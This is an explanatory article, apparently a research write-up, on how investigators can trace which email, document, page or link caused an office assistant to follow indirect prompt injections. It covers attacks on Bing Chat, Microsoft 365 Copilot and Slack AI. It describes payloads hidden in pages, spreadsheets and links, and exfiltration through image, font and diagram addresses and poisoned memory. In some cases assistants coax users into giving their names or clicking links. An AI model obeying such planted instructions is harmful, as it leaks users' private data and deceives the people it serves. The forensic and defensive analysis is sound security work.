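# Tracing the source of indirect prompt injection in published attacks on office assistants

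## What it means to trace an assistant's action to one source

An office assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions about its user's work. Microsoft 365 Copilot does this with the emails, files, chats and meetings that a company keeps in Microsoft's services, and Slack AI does it with the messages in a company's Slack workspace. Much of that material comes from other people, some of them strangers. Since 2023, security researchers have published a series of attacks in which they planted instructions, called the payload, in an email, a document or a web page, and an assistant that read the item carried them out. An attack is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions are in content the assistant reads rather than in what its user types.

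Source attribution means showing which email, document, message or page caused a given action of the assistant. Accounts of these attacks usually name one source, such as an email that made the assistant leak a file. Attribution is difficult because the assistant has typically read many other texts by the time it acts, and its answer doesn't reliably show which text caused the action.

### From request to answer

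In Microsoft's description of the Copilot architecture, a user first types a request in an application such as Word. Copilot then searches the user's emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives it access to them. It adds what it finds to the request and sends the enlarged request to the model, which writes a response. The search runs with the user's own permissions, so Copilot cannot open files that the user cannot open, such as a colleague's private documents. It can still retrieve a hostile email from the user's own inbox, because the user has permission to read it.

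The search step is called retrieval. The context is everything the model receives for one answer: the developer's system instructions, the user's request and the retrieved content. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that assistants retrieve content because a model's training did not include a company's private documents. The assistant inserts relevant passages into the prompt, and they shift the model's predictions towards a useful answer. An attacker also relies on retrieved text shifting the model's predictions.

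Copilot processes the model's response before the user sees it. Microsoft's training page on how Copilot works describes security, compliance and privacy checks and some further calls to Microsoft Graph. The application then displays the text with its links, images and citations, which are references beside an answer to the items the assistant drew on. Images can leak data because a browser loads an image by sending a request to the address where it is stored, and that address can hold other information, such as a piece of the user's data. Microsoft (2025) lists this among the known routes for exfiltration, the sending of private data to a server the attacker controls. A link with data in its address does the same once the user clicks it.

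### One run of text

The assistant is vulnerable because it joins the user's request and the outside text into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model operates. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database, to which a developer can send commands and data separately so that the engine never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it. Willison likewise writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that once the texts are in one sequence, the model cannot take into account where each token came from.

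That is slightly too strong, because developers do mark where each part of the context came from. They wrap it in tags that identify it as, for example, the user's words or material that a tool fetched. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine how models represent the text. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four models, using identical text in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then wrapped users' words from 200 real conversations in the tag for fetched material. The classifiers still put the probability of user text at 76 to 88 per cent, and never put the probability of fetched material above 20 per cent. The models' internal states depended more on how the words sounded than on the tag. Ye and colleagues did not test Copilot or Slack AI, and their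 models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to a commercial assistant. But they are a good reason not to treat a model's handling of its context as a record of who wrote what.

An assistant can act on a request inside a message even when no attacker wrote it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) instructed a model in a simulated email program to summarise messages and ignore any requests inside them. When an ordinary note about a team event asked its reader to send back a confirmation, the model sent one.

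Some researchers want to build the missing separation into the model. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the numerical representation of every data token, so that data and instructions have different representations from the start, and they report better resistance to injection. This would help with security but less with attribution, since marking text as data does not distinguish one email from the nineteen others in the same context. The software that assembles the context is better placed to trace sources, because it could record which item each passage came from. The company that runs the assistant decides whether the software keeps that record and whether anyone can read it.

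Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and observed that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. The person typing is the attacker in the older, direct form of the attack but the victim in the indirect form, and may never see the payload in the latter case. Finding a payload does not prove that an attack succeeded, because according to Microsoft an injection succeeds only if the model follows it. Microsoft also notes that many injections have no effect on security.

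### Four claims

"That email made Copilot leak the file" is a short sentence with four claims folded into it:

1. The assistant retrieved the email.
2. The payload in the email reached the model as part of the context.
3. The payload changed what the model did.
4. The resulting action had its effect outside the assistant.

Each can be false while the one before it is true, and the evidence for one is seldom enough for the next.

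Even if the assistant certainly retrieved an email, a filter may have stopped it. Microsoft runs a classifier, Prompt Shields, over outside content, and an application that gets a warning from it must block the prompt or take some other protective step. If a document is long, it may also be unclear which part entered the prompt. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a tracing system that logs each text chunk's identifier and exact position in the prompt. Investigators could settle the second claim by checking such a log. David C advises developers more broadly to consider logging the model's full input and output.

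The third claim is about cause, and it is the most difficult because it is easy to mistake a text that agrees with the output for the text that produced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the model relied on that document. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

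In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models answered from retrieved passages or from their training. They replaced a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the same question again. If a model still gave the original fact, it had answered from its training. Across six fairly small models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims they could check came from training. On the four larger of the Qwen and Llama models tested, 89 to 100 per cent of those claims still carried a citation. This error matters less for leaked data, because an assistant that reveals a private password can hardly have learned it in training, but a citation can still look right and misidentify the text that the model used.

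*Needle-in-RAG* separately reports the span of text that best supports an answer and the smallest span whose removal disrupts that answer. *AttriGuard* (2026), a proposed defence for assistants that use tools, gives the security reason for insisting on cause. Attribution by plausibility is easy to manipulate, because an attacker who writes the payload can also make it look innocent.

An alarming answer on a screen does not establish that any data left the company. The assistant may strip out the model's link before display, the browser may refuse to load the image, or the user may never click. A request that arrives at the attacker's server with a real password in it proves that the password got out, but it does not by itself identify the text that caused the leak.

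### Instruction source and data source

Suppose Ines, who works in purchasing, keeps a private note with the password for a supplier's website. Someone with a guest account posts a message in a channel she can read. The message mentions the supplier so that searches for the supplier will find it, and it instructs any assistant that reads it to put the password in the address of a link to an outside site. A week later, Ines asks her assistant for the supplier password. The assistant retrieves the note and the message, and its answer contains the link. When she clicks it, the password is sent to the guest's server.

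The leak required both the message and the note. Without the message, only Ines would have got her password, and without the note, the link would have had no password to carry. The message is the instruction source, the item containing the instructions the assistant followed. The note is the data source, the item whose contents leaked. The company needs the message to find the attacker and the note to know which password to change.

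A citation is likely to identify only the source of the leaked information, not the source of the instruction to leak it. The password is in Ines's note, so an assistant that cites the note has cited correctly, and a reader who checks the reference will find the password there. The message containing the instruction supports no statement in the answer, so an ordinary citation would not refer to it. A reader who relies on the citation alone will therefore conclude that Ines's note was at fault. A claim to have found "the source" of a leak is incomplete unless it is clear which of these two sources it means.

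### The kinds of evidence

Researchers know which source they intended because they wrote the payload and chose where to plant it. Many add a marker string, a distinctive word, phrase or address that they can recognise in the output. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues used the same idea to measure how well models separate instructions from data. In one of their tests, the model has to judge the mood of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends with a request to name a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the planted request, since a judgement of mood would not otherwise include that word. They scored each model by how often such a word stayed out of the answer when the request was in the data, counting only cases where the same request produced the word when placed in the instructions. No model they tested scored high. A marker string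 in the output is strong evidence for the third claim, so long as nothing else the model received could have produced it.

The assistant itself produces the citations. Microsoft's support page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* presents them as something users can check, but the attacker may have influenced them too. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *TracLLM* that injected instructions can mislead a model into citing the wrong texts. Visible search steps are the searches that an assistant displays. In some versions of Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft, users can read the exact queries sent to Bing, though a query alone does not show which result the model acted on.

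Two kinds of evidence are logs. A receiving-server log records each request to the server where the data is sent, including the request's contents, and is the most direct evidence on the fourth claim. An audit record is a service's entry about an interaction with an assistant. Microsoft's entries for Copilot include the user, the time and references to the files and sites that Copilot accessed, with a field for whether Microsoft's systems detected an injection in a given item. These entries can show that Copilot accessed an item and that Microsoft's systems suspected an injection in it, but not that the item caused the assistant's action.

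The with-and-without test checks causation directly by running the same request with the suspected source present and again with it absent, then comparing the results. It works only if the effect recurs. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one suitable incident in a simulated bank and reran it twice with the suspect record in place and twice without it. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so removing the record did not show whether it had caused the incident.

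### Knowing the answer beforehand

A researcher who demonstrates an attack starts with a known payload and observes its effect. Researchers who test tracing methods also have the advantage of knowing the payload beforehand. Wang and colleagues use the term context traceback for the task of finding the texts in a context that contributed most to an output. In one evaluation, their method recovered 89 per cent of the malicious texts, a figure they could compute because they knew which texts were malicious.

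An investigator works backwards from the action, and may have an odd request in a network log and a user who remembers asking something harmless. She does not know the payload's wording, so she has no marker string to search for. The payload's author may also have told the assistant not to mention it, as in EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Copilot that Reddy and Gujral analyse. She can still guess the source, and may guess well. Yun and colleagues gave a language model, Sonnet, the saved logs of 64 actions in their simulated bank and asked which earlier records the acting assistant had cited. The citations were short labels, and in one condition Yun and colleagues withheld the table that linked labels to records. In 28 cases the question could not be answered without that table. Sonnet gave a definite answer in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were right. Yun and colleagues counted all 26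 as unsupported, because no one could have used the evidence Sonnet had to tell the 22 correct answers from the other four.

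## Bing Chat, 2023: instructions in web pages

Microsoft added a chatbot called Bing Chat to its search engine in February 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read web pages during a conversation. Greshake and colleagues released the first version of their paper that month, before they had access to Bing Chat, so they had tested their attacks only on applications they had built themselves. By the May 2023 version, they had also tested many attacks on Bing Chat. The paper presents the two sets of results side by side, but they differ in how well they show where an instruction came from.

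### The mock applications

Each mock application was a chat program built on one of OpenAI's models, with fake tools such as web search, email, an address book and a store of notes. When the model called the search tool, the program returned text that Greshake and colleagues had prepared, and when the model sent an email, nothing left the computer. They set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token each time, so that repeated runs should produce much the same output.

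Several attacks ran only in this setting. In one, an email contained an instruction to send copies of the message to everyone in the address book, and the assistant did so. In another, the model saved to its notes an instruction to talk like a pirate. Greshake and colleagues then reset the model and reported that it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, after which it talked like a pirate again.

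The attack with the clearest trail used a Wikipedia article about Albert Einstein with a short payload in the middle. In *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for the 2023 Black Hat security conference, Greshake, Endres and colleagues wrote that about 1 per cent of the context can be enough. The user asked where Einstein was born. The model searched, received the article, and then searched for a meaningless string of letters and digits that the payload had named. The program returned another planted text, which contained the instruction to talk like a pirate, and the model told the user in pirate speech that Einstein was born in Ulm.

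Greshake and colleagues knew everything in the context because their own program had put it there. The model searched for the meaningless string, which appeared only in the payload in the Einstein article, so the search shows that the model had followed the payload. The instruction to use a pirate accent came from a second text that the model then fetched. Someone who noticed the accent and searched the Einstein article for pirates would have found no mention of them, even though the article had led the model to fetch that instruction.

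None of this establishes that a commercial product would behave the same way. In the published transcripts of the GPT-4 application, the program passes emails, web pages and search results to the model as system messages, which developers normally use for their own instructions. This gave the payloads more authority than a product needs to give them. The developer's instructions included a short warning to avoid prompt injections, but the model followed the payloads anyway.

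### The open page in the Edge sidebar

Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, if the user allowed it, let the model read the page open beside it. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat through this feature. They put payloads in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that the browser doesn't display, and opened the pages from their own computers so that nobody else's assistant would process them. They also put a demonstration on a public website, with the payload in text of size zero. Willison drew attention to this demonstration in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* on 1 March 2023.

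Greshake's team could not see Bing Chat's context, so they had to infer from the model's behaviour that a payload had reached it. In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, published in early March 2023, Greshake explained that Microsoft had not made clear how Bing Chat chose which content to read from which tab. The team knew only that it inserted some content from the current tab when a conversation in the sidebar began.

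The pirate persona makes that inference easy. All the pirate outputs in the paper come from mock applications, but the public demonstration produced the persona on Bing Chat itself. The payload was an instruction to act as an unrestricted bot with a pirate accent that had taken over from the usual assistant, and to find out the user's real name. Vice reported that Bing Chat greeted the user with an "Arr", said the regular chat was offline, and introduced itself as an unrestricted AI bot with a pirate accent. Greshake and colleagues had written the page, it was open at the time, and the greeting repeated an unusual phrase from it almost word for word.

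In one of Greshake's demonstrations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), Bing Chat posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get the user's credit card details. Greshake and colleagues ran the attack that matters most for leaks on both a mock application and Bing Chat. Its payload instructed the model to learn the user's name without arousing suspicion, put it into a link, and persuade the user to click.

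In a Bing Chat session partly reproduced in the paper, Greshake and colleagues played a user who asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans and what work they did. On learning that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. When the user gave the name John Smith, Bing Chat offered a link to an exclusive website, with a code that it claimed to have generated from the name. The code was the letters of "John Smith" in almost reverse order. The payload printed in the paper specifies the unaltered name, so the model apparently scrambled it without being told to, and anyone searching network traffic for the name would have missed it.

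Those friendly questions are weak evidence that the page influenced Bing Chat. Chatbots ask such questions, and Bing Chat had been producing unsettling conversations since its launch without an attacker, as the paper acknowledges. The link is much stronger evidence, because Greshake and colleagues had chosen its address and written it into the payload, and Bing Chat was unlikely to have got it anywhere else.

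The paper reports no receiving-server log, so it does not establish whether the name would have reached an attacker. In the printed session, the code follows a hash sign, and browsers do not send that part of an address to the server, so a script on the destination page would have had to read the code and pass it on. The Black Hat slides show a variant with the name in the main part of the address, which a server's log would record as soon as the user clicked. Both versions needed the click, unlike the image attack on Bing Chat that the security researcher Johann Rehberger described the same year in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*.

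### The comparison that is missing

Greshake and colleagues do not report holding the conversation about the user's name without the payload, or how many times they ran any attack. They write that a proper measurement would need repeated generations and varied prompts and topics, and leave it to future work. Without giving figures, they say that their payloads often worked on the first attempt, and that one telling Bing Chat not to search succeeded often but not consistently.

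"Not what you've signed up for" compares manipulated and ordinary Bing Chat answers for three other attacks. For two attacks meant to make Bing Chat less useful, it prints the answers side by side. For the third, which made Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, it notes that an ordinary Bing Chat correctly summarised an article that the manipulated one had got wrong. Even then, the researchers couldn't tell whether the payload alone had caused the error, because the model also receives its own earlier answers as input during a conversation, and a false answer may keep steering it.

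The missing comparison matters little for the pirate greeting or the link, but without it nobody can tell how often Bing Chat would have asked the same friendly questions in an ordinary conversation about the weather.

The page open when a user notices odd behavior is also weaker evidence of the injection's source than it seems. Greshake wrote in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (21 March 2023) that a payload's effect persisted as the user moved to other websites and tabs. It ended only when the user reset the chat on a page without a payload. A victim who noticed something odd half an hour later could easily have had a harmless page open.

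Greshake also reported that Bing Chat found Vice's article about the attack through a search and began to imitate the attack on its own user. He wrote that the article contained no prompt injection, but it quoted two sentences of the payload, including the instruction to find out the user's name. The quotation may have triggered the behaviour, or the journalist's description may have been enough. Giving Bing Chat the article without those two sentences could show which, but Greshake reports no such test. In either case, an investigator who traced the behaviour to its source would have found a news story that was not meant as an attack.

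### The word "cow"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, ran a much simpler test. Using white text invisible to human readers, he added a sentence to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" somewhere in its output. MIT Technology Review reported on 3 April 2023 that the model later generated a biography of him that said he had won several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". The magazine does not date the test. It attributes the remark to GPT-4, presumably because Bing Chat ran on that model. Willison mentions that Mark Riedl, another computer science professor, planted a similar note on his academic profile.

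The magazine quotes one output and mentions no comparison with an unaltered page. Yet the result is convincing, and a little arithmetic explains why. Suppose that with the planted text in its context the model includes the word half the time, and that without it one biography of a computer scientist in 10,000 mentions cows. Both figures are made up for illustration. The word is then 5,000 times as likely with the planted text as without it. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the observation should change someone's mind:

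odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the word with the text ÷ probability of the word without it)

A sceptic might think there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the planted text reached the model, which is odds of 1 to 9. After she sees one biography that mentions cows, her odds become 5,000 to 9, a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

The result is strong evidence mainly because "cow" so rarely appears in a biography by chance. Even if the model obeyed the planted text only one time in twenty, the likelihood ratio would be 500, and the sceptic's probability would rise from 10 per cent to about 98. The word "professor" would have provided almost no evidence. It might appear in 95 per cent of Narayanan's biographies anyway and in 99 per cent with the planted text, which would move the sceptic only from 10 per cent to 10.4. The string in the Einstein test is an even better marker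 than "cow", since a model would practically never search for it by chance.

An absent marker is much less informative. On the same figures, a biography without cows would only lower the sceptic's estimate from 10 per cent to about 5, because the model follows the planted instruction only half the time. One success shows only that the attack worked on that occasion, and measuring how often it works takes many runs.

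The calculation assumes that the planted text is the only unusual source of the word. It shows that the model read and followed the text, but not which page the text came from. Biographies get copied, for instance by conference organisers. If a conference website had copied Narayanan's page with the hidden sentence intact, the word "cow" would be equally likely from either page. The likelihood ratio between the two pages would be 1, so the output could not show which one the model had read. A researcher can avoid this by planting a different word in each copy, but only in copies she controls.

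MIT Technology Review printed the hidden sentence in full, so a chatbot could afterwards have picked it up from the magazine, much as Bing Chat picked up the pirate attack from Vice. Narayanan's own page also changed, and by July 2024 the version on Princeton's website addressed its request to chatbots in general. There is less doubt about the source in the tests that Greshake and colleagues ran on files on their own computers. No search engine had indexed those files, so Bing Chat could have reached them only through the open tab. It might in principle have found the same wording in the prompts that the team shared on GitHub, a website for publishing code.

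Someone who asked for the biography without knowing about the planted text might have taken the remark about cows for one of the odd mistakes that language models make. If she had suspected more, she could have searched the code of Narayanan's page for the word and found the white text. Choosing a word after seeing the output is normally a poor method, since most answers contain some unusual word that will also appear on some page. Here the page also contained an instruction to use the word, which would have been good evidence even for someone who didn't know about the planted text. The user whom Bing Chat asked about a pen name had no such word to search for, at least until the link appeared.

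### Microsoft's response

Greshake and colleagues informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security once they realised the attacks worked on Bing Chat. Microsoft told Vice in March 2023 that it was taking appropriate action to protect customers, and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. In April, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led the company's AI security efforts, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet at this point". He declined to say whether his team had found evidence of indirect prompt injection before the launch. In July 2026, Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* relayed a report on researchers who argue that models cannot be made fully secure because of how they identify who is instructing them.

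Greshake wrote that by 21 March 2023 Microsoft had stopped Bing Chat from reading any page hosted at github.io, where GitHub hosts its users' websites. He did not know why. The block covered only that host, so an attacker could have put the same text anywhere else, including in a comment on someone else's page.

The block created a rough version of the comparison that the paper lacks. Greshake had a demonstration page on GitHub with a payload that removed Bing Chat's restrictions. He told readers that the payload no longer worked there but did work if they saved the page and opened it from their own computer. The text was the same in both cases, and the effect depended on whether Bing Chat could read it. However, he offered this as a practical tip, without counts, and the payload was not the one that asked for the user's name. An investigator who opened the original page after the block would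 have found Bing Chat behaving normally, and might have wrongly ruled out a page that had been the source a few weeks earlier.

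## Images that carried data out, 2023 to 2026

Johann Rehberger's image attack on Bing Chat worked without the user clicking anything. He also published what his server received, providing direct evidence of a leak, which Greshake and colleagues' paper lacked.

### How an image request carries data

Chat assistants commonly write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. When an answer includes an image's address, the application converts the Markdown into HTML, and the browser requests the image without asking the user. An attacker can therefore use a payload to instruct the assistant to show an image from the attacker's website and add the user's password to the end of the image's address. The server logs the request, including the password, even if the image doesn't exist.

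Many products had this weakness. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists five earlier examples, including ChatGPT and Amazon Q, and describes GitHub's fix, which was to stop displaying images from untrusted websites. EchoLeak also used an image to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

### Rehberger's test on Bing Chat

Rehberger put his payload on a web page that had a secret further down. An attacker might place such a payload in a comment or an advertisement. The payload instructed Bing Chat to announce once that the injection had succeeded, wait two turns, and then show an image whose address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords or secrets on the page.

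According to Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, the payload took control of Bing Chat as soon as he began using it on the page. The image followed two turns later, and his server received the encoded text containing the secret. This is good evidence for all four claims in "that page made Bing Chat leak the secret". The announcement shows that the payload reached the model and the model followed it. The image had the address Rehberger had chosen, and the request reached his server.

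Attribution was also unusually easy because the one page Rehberger had open was the source of both the instructions and the data. Anyone who traced the secret back to that page would have found the payload there too, whereas Ines's note and the guest's message were separate items.

If the user had moved to a harmless page during the two-turn delay, an investigator could have mistaken that page for the source, since Greshake had found that a payload's effect could persist. The summary in the image's address would have been a clue, but it might have described the new page instead of the one with the payload. Rehberger did not report testing this scenario.

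Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. On 15 June he learned that Microsoft had fixed it, and his earlier payloads no longer worked. The fix was at least partly a content security policy, a list of the places from which a browser may load a page's images and other resources. For images, Rehberger found only a few addresses on the list, all under bing.com.

Such a policy blocks the request, but the model may still follow the payload, so an empty log after the fix would be poor evidence that a page was harmless. Rehberger also suspected that Bing Chat had put his website on a blocklist. If so, a repeat test using the same website could have failed for that reason alone.

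### What the receiving server's log proves

A web server's log entry typically records the time of a request, the address requested and the network address of the machine that sent it. It proves that the request arrived, when it arrived and what data it contained. If the data include a password that exists in only one file, the entry also indicates that the data came from that file.

The log entry does not show which document contained the instruction, since the same payload in an email, a spreadsheet or a web page would produce the same request. The log alone also does not prove that an assistant was involved, because anyone who knew the password could type the address into a browser and leave a similar entry. Rehberger's video and screenshots address this doubt by showing the conversation that led to the request. Browsers sometimes also send the server the address of the website that displayed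 an image, but this would identify the assistant's website, not the document the assistant had read.

There is also the practical difficulty that the attacker has this log and the victim doesn't. The victim's company may have its own records, for example from a web proxy, a server that passes on its employees' web traffic. But most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the company decrypts it, the proxy may record the name of the destination server without the rest of the address, which contains the stolen data. An investigator might know only that an employee's browser contacted an unfamiliar website at 10:42.

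### A different address in each planted item

A researcher who controls the payloads can make the server log much more informative by planting the same payload in an email and a spreadsheet, but with a different long random string in each image address. If the email's string arrives at her server, the text of the email must have reached the model. She could also put a different dummy password in each private file. A single log entry would then identify both the document that carried the instructions and the file that the data came from.

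If the email and the spreadsheet are both in the context, the model might follow the instructions in one and copy the address from the other, so she should also test each item alone. A reply that quotes the email contains the same string, so she can tell from the log which text the assistant read, but not which copy.

None of the reports discussed here describes planting several items with different addresses and using the log to tell which one was the source. The closest is Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger's 2026 account of attacks on several versions of Copilot. His planted documents pointed to different folders on one server, one for an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and another for an attack on the Copilot in the Edge browser. Someone reading the log could have used the folders to tell the attacks apart, but these were separate demonstrations on separate products,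 and Rehberger does not say he chose the folders for this purpose.

A 2024 demonstration that Willison describes also used two addresses, but to reveal whether Microsoft's quarterly earnings had exceeded 53 billion dollars. Hidden text in an email told Copilot to choose one web page if they had and the other if they had not. The choice did not identify which item had contained the instruction, because both addresses were in the same email.

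Another of Rehberger's 2026 demonstrations shows how useful a distinctive address could be. He hid an instruction in a biography of Albert Einstein, which a user uploaded and asked Copilot to summarise. Copilot ended its summary by asking whether the information had been helpful. When the user replied, Copilot saved a new "memory", a note it would consult in later conversations. The note was an instruction to respond to any password by displaying a small web page with a font from Rehberger's server, and to put the password in the font's address. Browsers request fonts much as they request images.

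The password then leaked in a new conversation that did not include the biography. An investigator who examined only that conversation would have found Copilot acting on its own saved memory. A random string in the font's address would still have pointed to the biography, because Copilot had copied the address from there. Microsoft's audit records would have helped less. According to Microsoft's documentation as of 13 April 2026, which Rehberger quotes, changes to Copilot's memory create no audit entries. Microsoft told him in December 2025 that it had fixed the memory attack, and it fixed the leak through fonts on 5 March 2026.

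### A button that vanished and an image that never appeared

In 2025 the security researcher Adam Logue got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a diagram that the user had to click. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) describes the attack. Logue prepared an Excel file that looked like a financial report and hid instructions in it in white text. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot searched the user's recent emails and encoded their contents. It then told the user that the document was sensitive and required a login, and displayed a login button. The button was a diagram made with Mermaid, a tool that draws diagrams from text, and it linked to an address containing the encoded emails.

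After the click, an attacker could decode the emails from the server's log. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* gives Burp Collaborator as an example of a suitable server. Zenity's *Outsmarting Copilot* explains that this testing tool captures both DNS and HTTP requests. A DNS request only looks up where to find a named server, so in this attack it would have shown that something was about to contact the server. The emails were in the HTTP request, which contains the rest of the address.

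The order of events helps to identify the source of the instructions. The user asked Copilot to summarize one spreadsheet, and Copilot searched the mailbox. The emails it found cannot have caused that search, so the instructions must have come from the spreadsheet, unless Copilot had already read something else. Someone who had only the decoded log would see only emails, and might well start looking for the source in the mailbox.

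After the click, the user's screen would have been little help in tracing the attack. The button turned into a frame that displayed whatever the attacker's server sent back, and Logue had the server send a picture of Microsoft's login page. The frame disappeared from the chat a few seconds later. If the user had never clicked, the server would have received nothing, even though Copilot had followed every instruction in the spreadsheet.

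Logue sent Microsoft the full report on 15 August 2025. Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first but confirmed it on 8 September, after he supplied videos. By 26 September, Microsoft had fixed the problem by removing clickable links from Copilot's diagrams.

*Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, by the security company Checkmarx, describes how an assistant that relies on an attacker-controlled web page, such as an article, can leak data through an image. In the demonstration, the assistant leaked a Claude access key that Checkmarx had deactivated beforehand. The image never appeared on the screen, but the request still reached the address Checkmarx had set up to receive it, so a user's report of seeing no image does not rule out a leak.

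Checkmarx calls the product Microsoft Copilot Chat, but the test seems to have involved a programming assistant. The key came from a developer's working environment, and Microsoft's reply refers to users who trust the code they choose to run. The test is therefore weaker evidence about how an office assistant would behave.

Checkmarx reported the problem on 15 October 2025, and Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. Microsoft did not dispute that the key had leaked. It said the behaviour did not count as a security vulnerability under its classification because it required several actions that users would not take by default, did not reproduce reliably across environments, and came with warnings. Checkmarx disagreed, arguing that Microsoft should have restricted where the assistant could load images from.

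Microsoft's remark about reproduction also matters for attribution. If a leak occurs in some environments and not in others, a single run without the suspected web page that produces no leak is weak evidence that the page caused the leak. The investigator first needs to know how often the leak occurs with the page present. Checkmarx doesn't report that rate or any run without the page.

### SearchLeak: an instruction in the link

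On 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which employees use to find emails, meetings and files. A link to this page can contain a search query, which runs when the page opens. Varonis put its payload in the query, which Copilot treated as instructions.

The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address and typed nothing. Copilot found an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing, before Microsoft's safeguard turned the image code into harmless text. Someone who saw that text in the finished answer might have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

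The search page's content security policy allowed images from Bing. The browser therefore sent its request to Bing's image search, and Bing's servers requested the picture from the attacker's server. In Varonis's example, the attacker's log contains a request for an image whose address includes the words "Your Security Code" and a six-digit number.

That entry is much like the one on Rehberger's server three years earlier. Both record a request for an image with private text in its address, although Rehberger's payload was in a web page and SearchLeak's was in a link. The visible difference is that Rehberger's server received the request from the user's browser, whereas the SearchLeak request came from Bing. The sender shows the route the data took but not where the instruction was, since a payload in a document could in principle have made Copilot use the same route. Routing the request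 through Bing also makes the attack harder to investigate from the victim's side, because the company's own proxy would have recorded only a visit to Bing.

Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. But it scored a medium 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which reflected the need for a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had no evidence that anyone had misused it. No victim is known to have had to trace a SearchLeak instruction to its source.

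### Telling a link from a document

Varonis knew the source because its researcher had written the link. An investigator starting from the outgoing request would have to consider whether the payload was in content Copilot had retrieved or in a link. Microsoft treats these as separate routes in a post about companies that hide promotional instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. It uses "cross-prompt injection", its term for indirect prompt injection, for instructions in documents, emails and web pages. Text in a link goes straight into the assistant's input field.

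The full text of the request would be the best evidence, because it would show whether the request itself told Copilot to put an email's subject line into an image address. If it read "summarise this report", the instruction must have come from somewhere else, such as a document. But Microsoft's audit logs do not store the full text of prompts and responses, according to TechInformed's report on the company's guide to investigating AI incidents. Microsoft says another tool in Purview, its compliance service, can capture that text if the investigator has the right permissions and the customer has enabled the right policies.

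In SearchLeak, the audit record would probably show the link's instruction as the victim's own request, because she was signed in and her browser submitted the query from her account. This is an inference, since none of the published accounts includes an audit record. According to Microsoft, an audit record can include the application and identifiers for the conversation and its messages, as well as the user, the time and the items accessed. None of these fields appears designed to distinguish text the user typed from text a link supplied.

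The audit field for a detected injection is unlikely to correct this, because Microsoft ties that field to a resource Copilot accessed, and a query in a link is not such a resource. From the audit record alone, an employee who clicked a malicious link could look the same as one who deliberately told Copilot to send company email to an outside server.

Evidence that a user clicked a malicious link could clear her of suspicion. Microsoft recommends searching emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links for addresses that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, and says the same approach works on proxy logs and browser histories. The method is practical, as Microsoft's researchers found 50 different promotional prompts, from 31 companies, in links they reviewed over 60 days. However, their sample searches look for words such as "remember", which a SearchLeak link doesn't need.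 Varonis advises looking for search links that contain web code or instructions to put data into image addresses. If the user clicked such a link a few seconds before Copilot searched the mailbox, that would be strong evidence that the instructions came from the link.

The investigator could still misidentify the source if the attacker had emailed the link. The mailbox would then contain a message with the whole payload, and a search for the attacker's address might find it. If the payload asked for recent mail, Copilot might even have retrieved that message, and the audit record could then list it among the resources accessed. An investigator would expect the same evidence if Copilot had followed instructions it read in the email, but here the instructions would have reached Copilot through the clicked link, before it read any email.

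Before Microsoft fixed the flaw, an investigator could have run two tests on a spare account to find out whether the instruction was in the email or the link. The first test would leave the email in the mailbox and ask Copilot an ordinary question that made it read the message, without clicking the link. The second would delete the email and open the link from somewhere else. A leak only in the second test would point to the link. Now that the flaw is fixed, opening the link should cause no leak, whether the original instruction was in the email or the link.

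## Slack AI, 2024: an answer that did not cite the attacker's message

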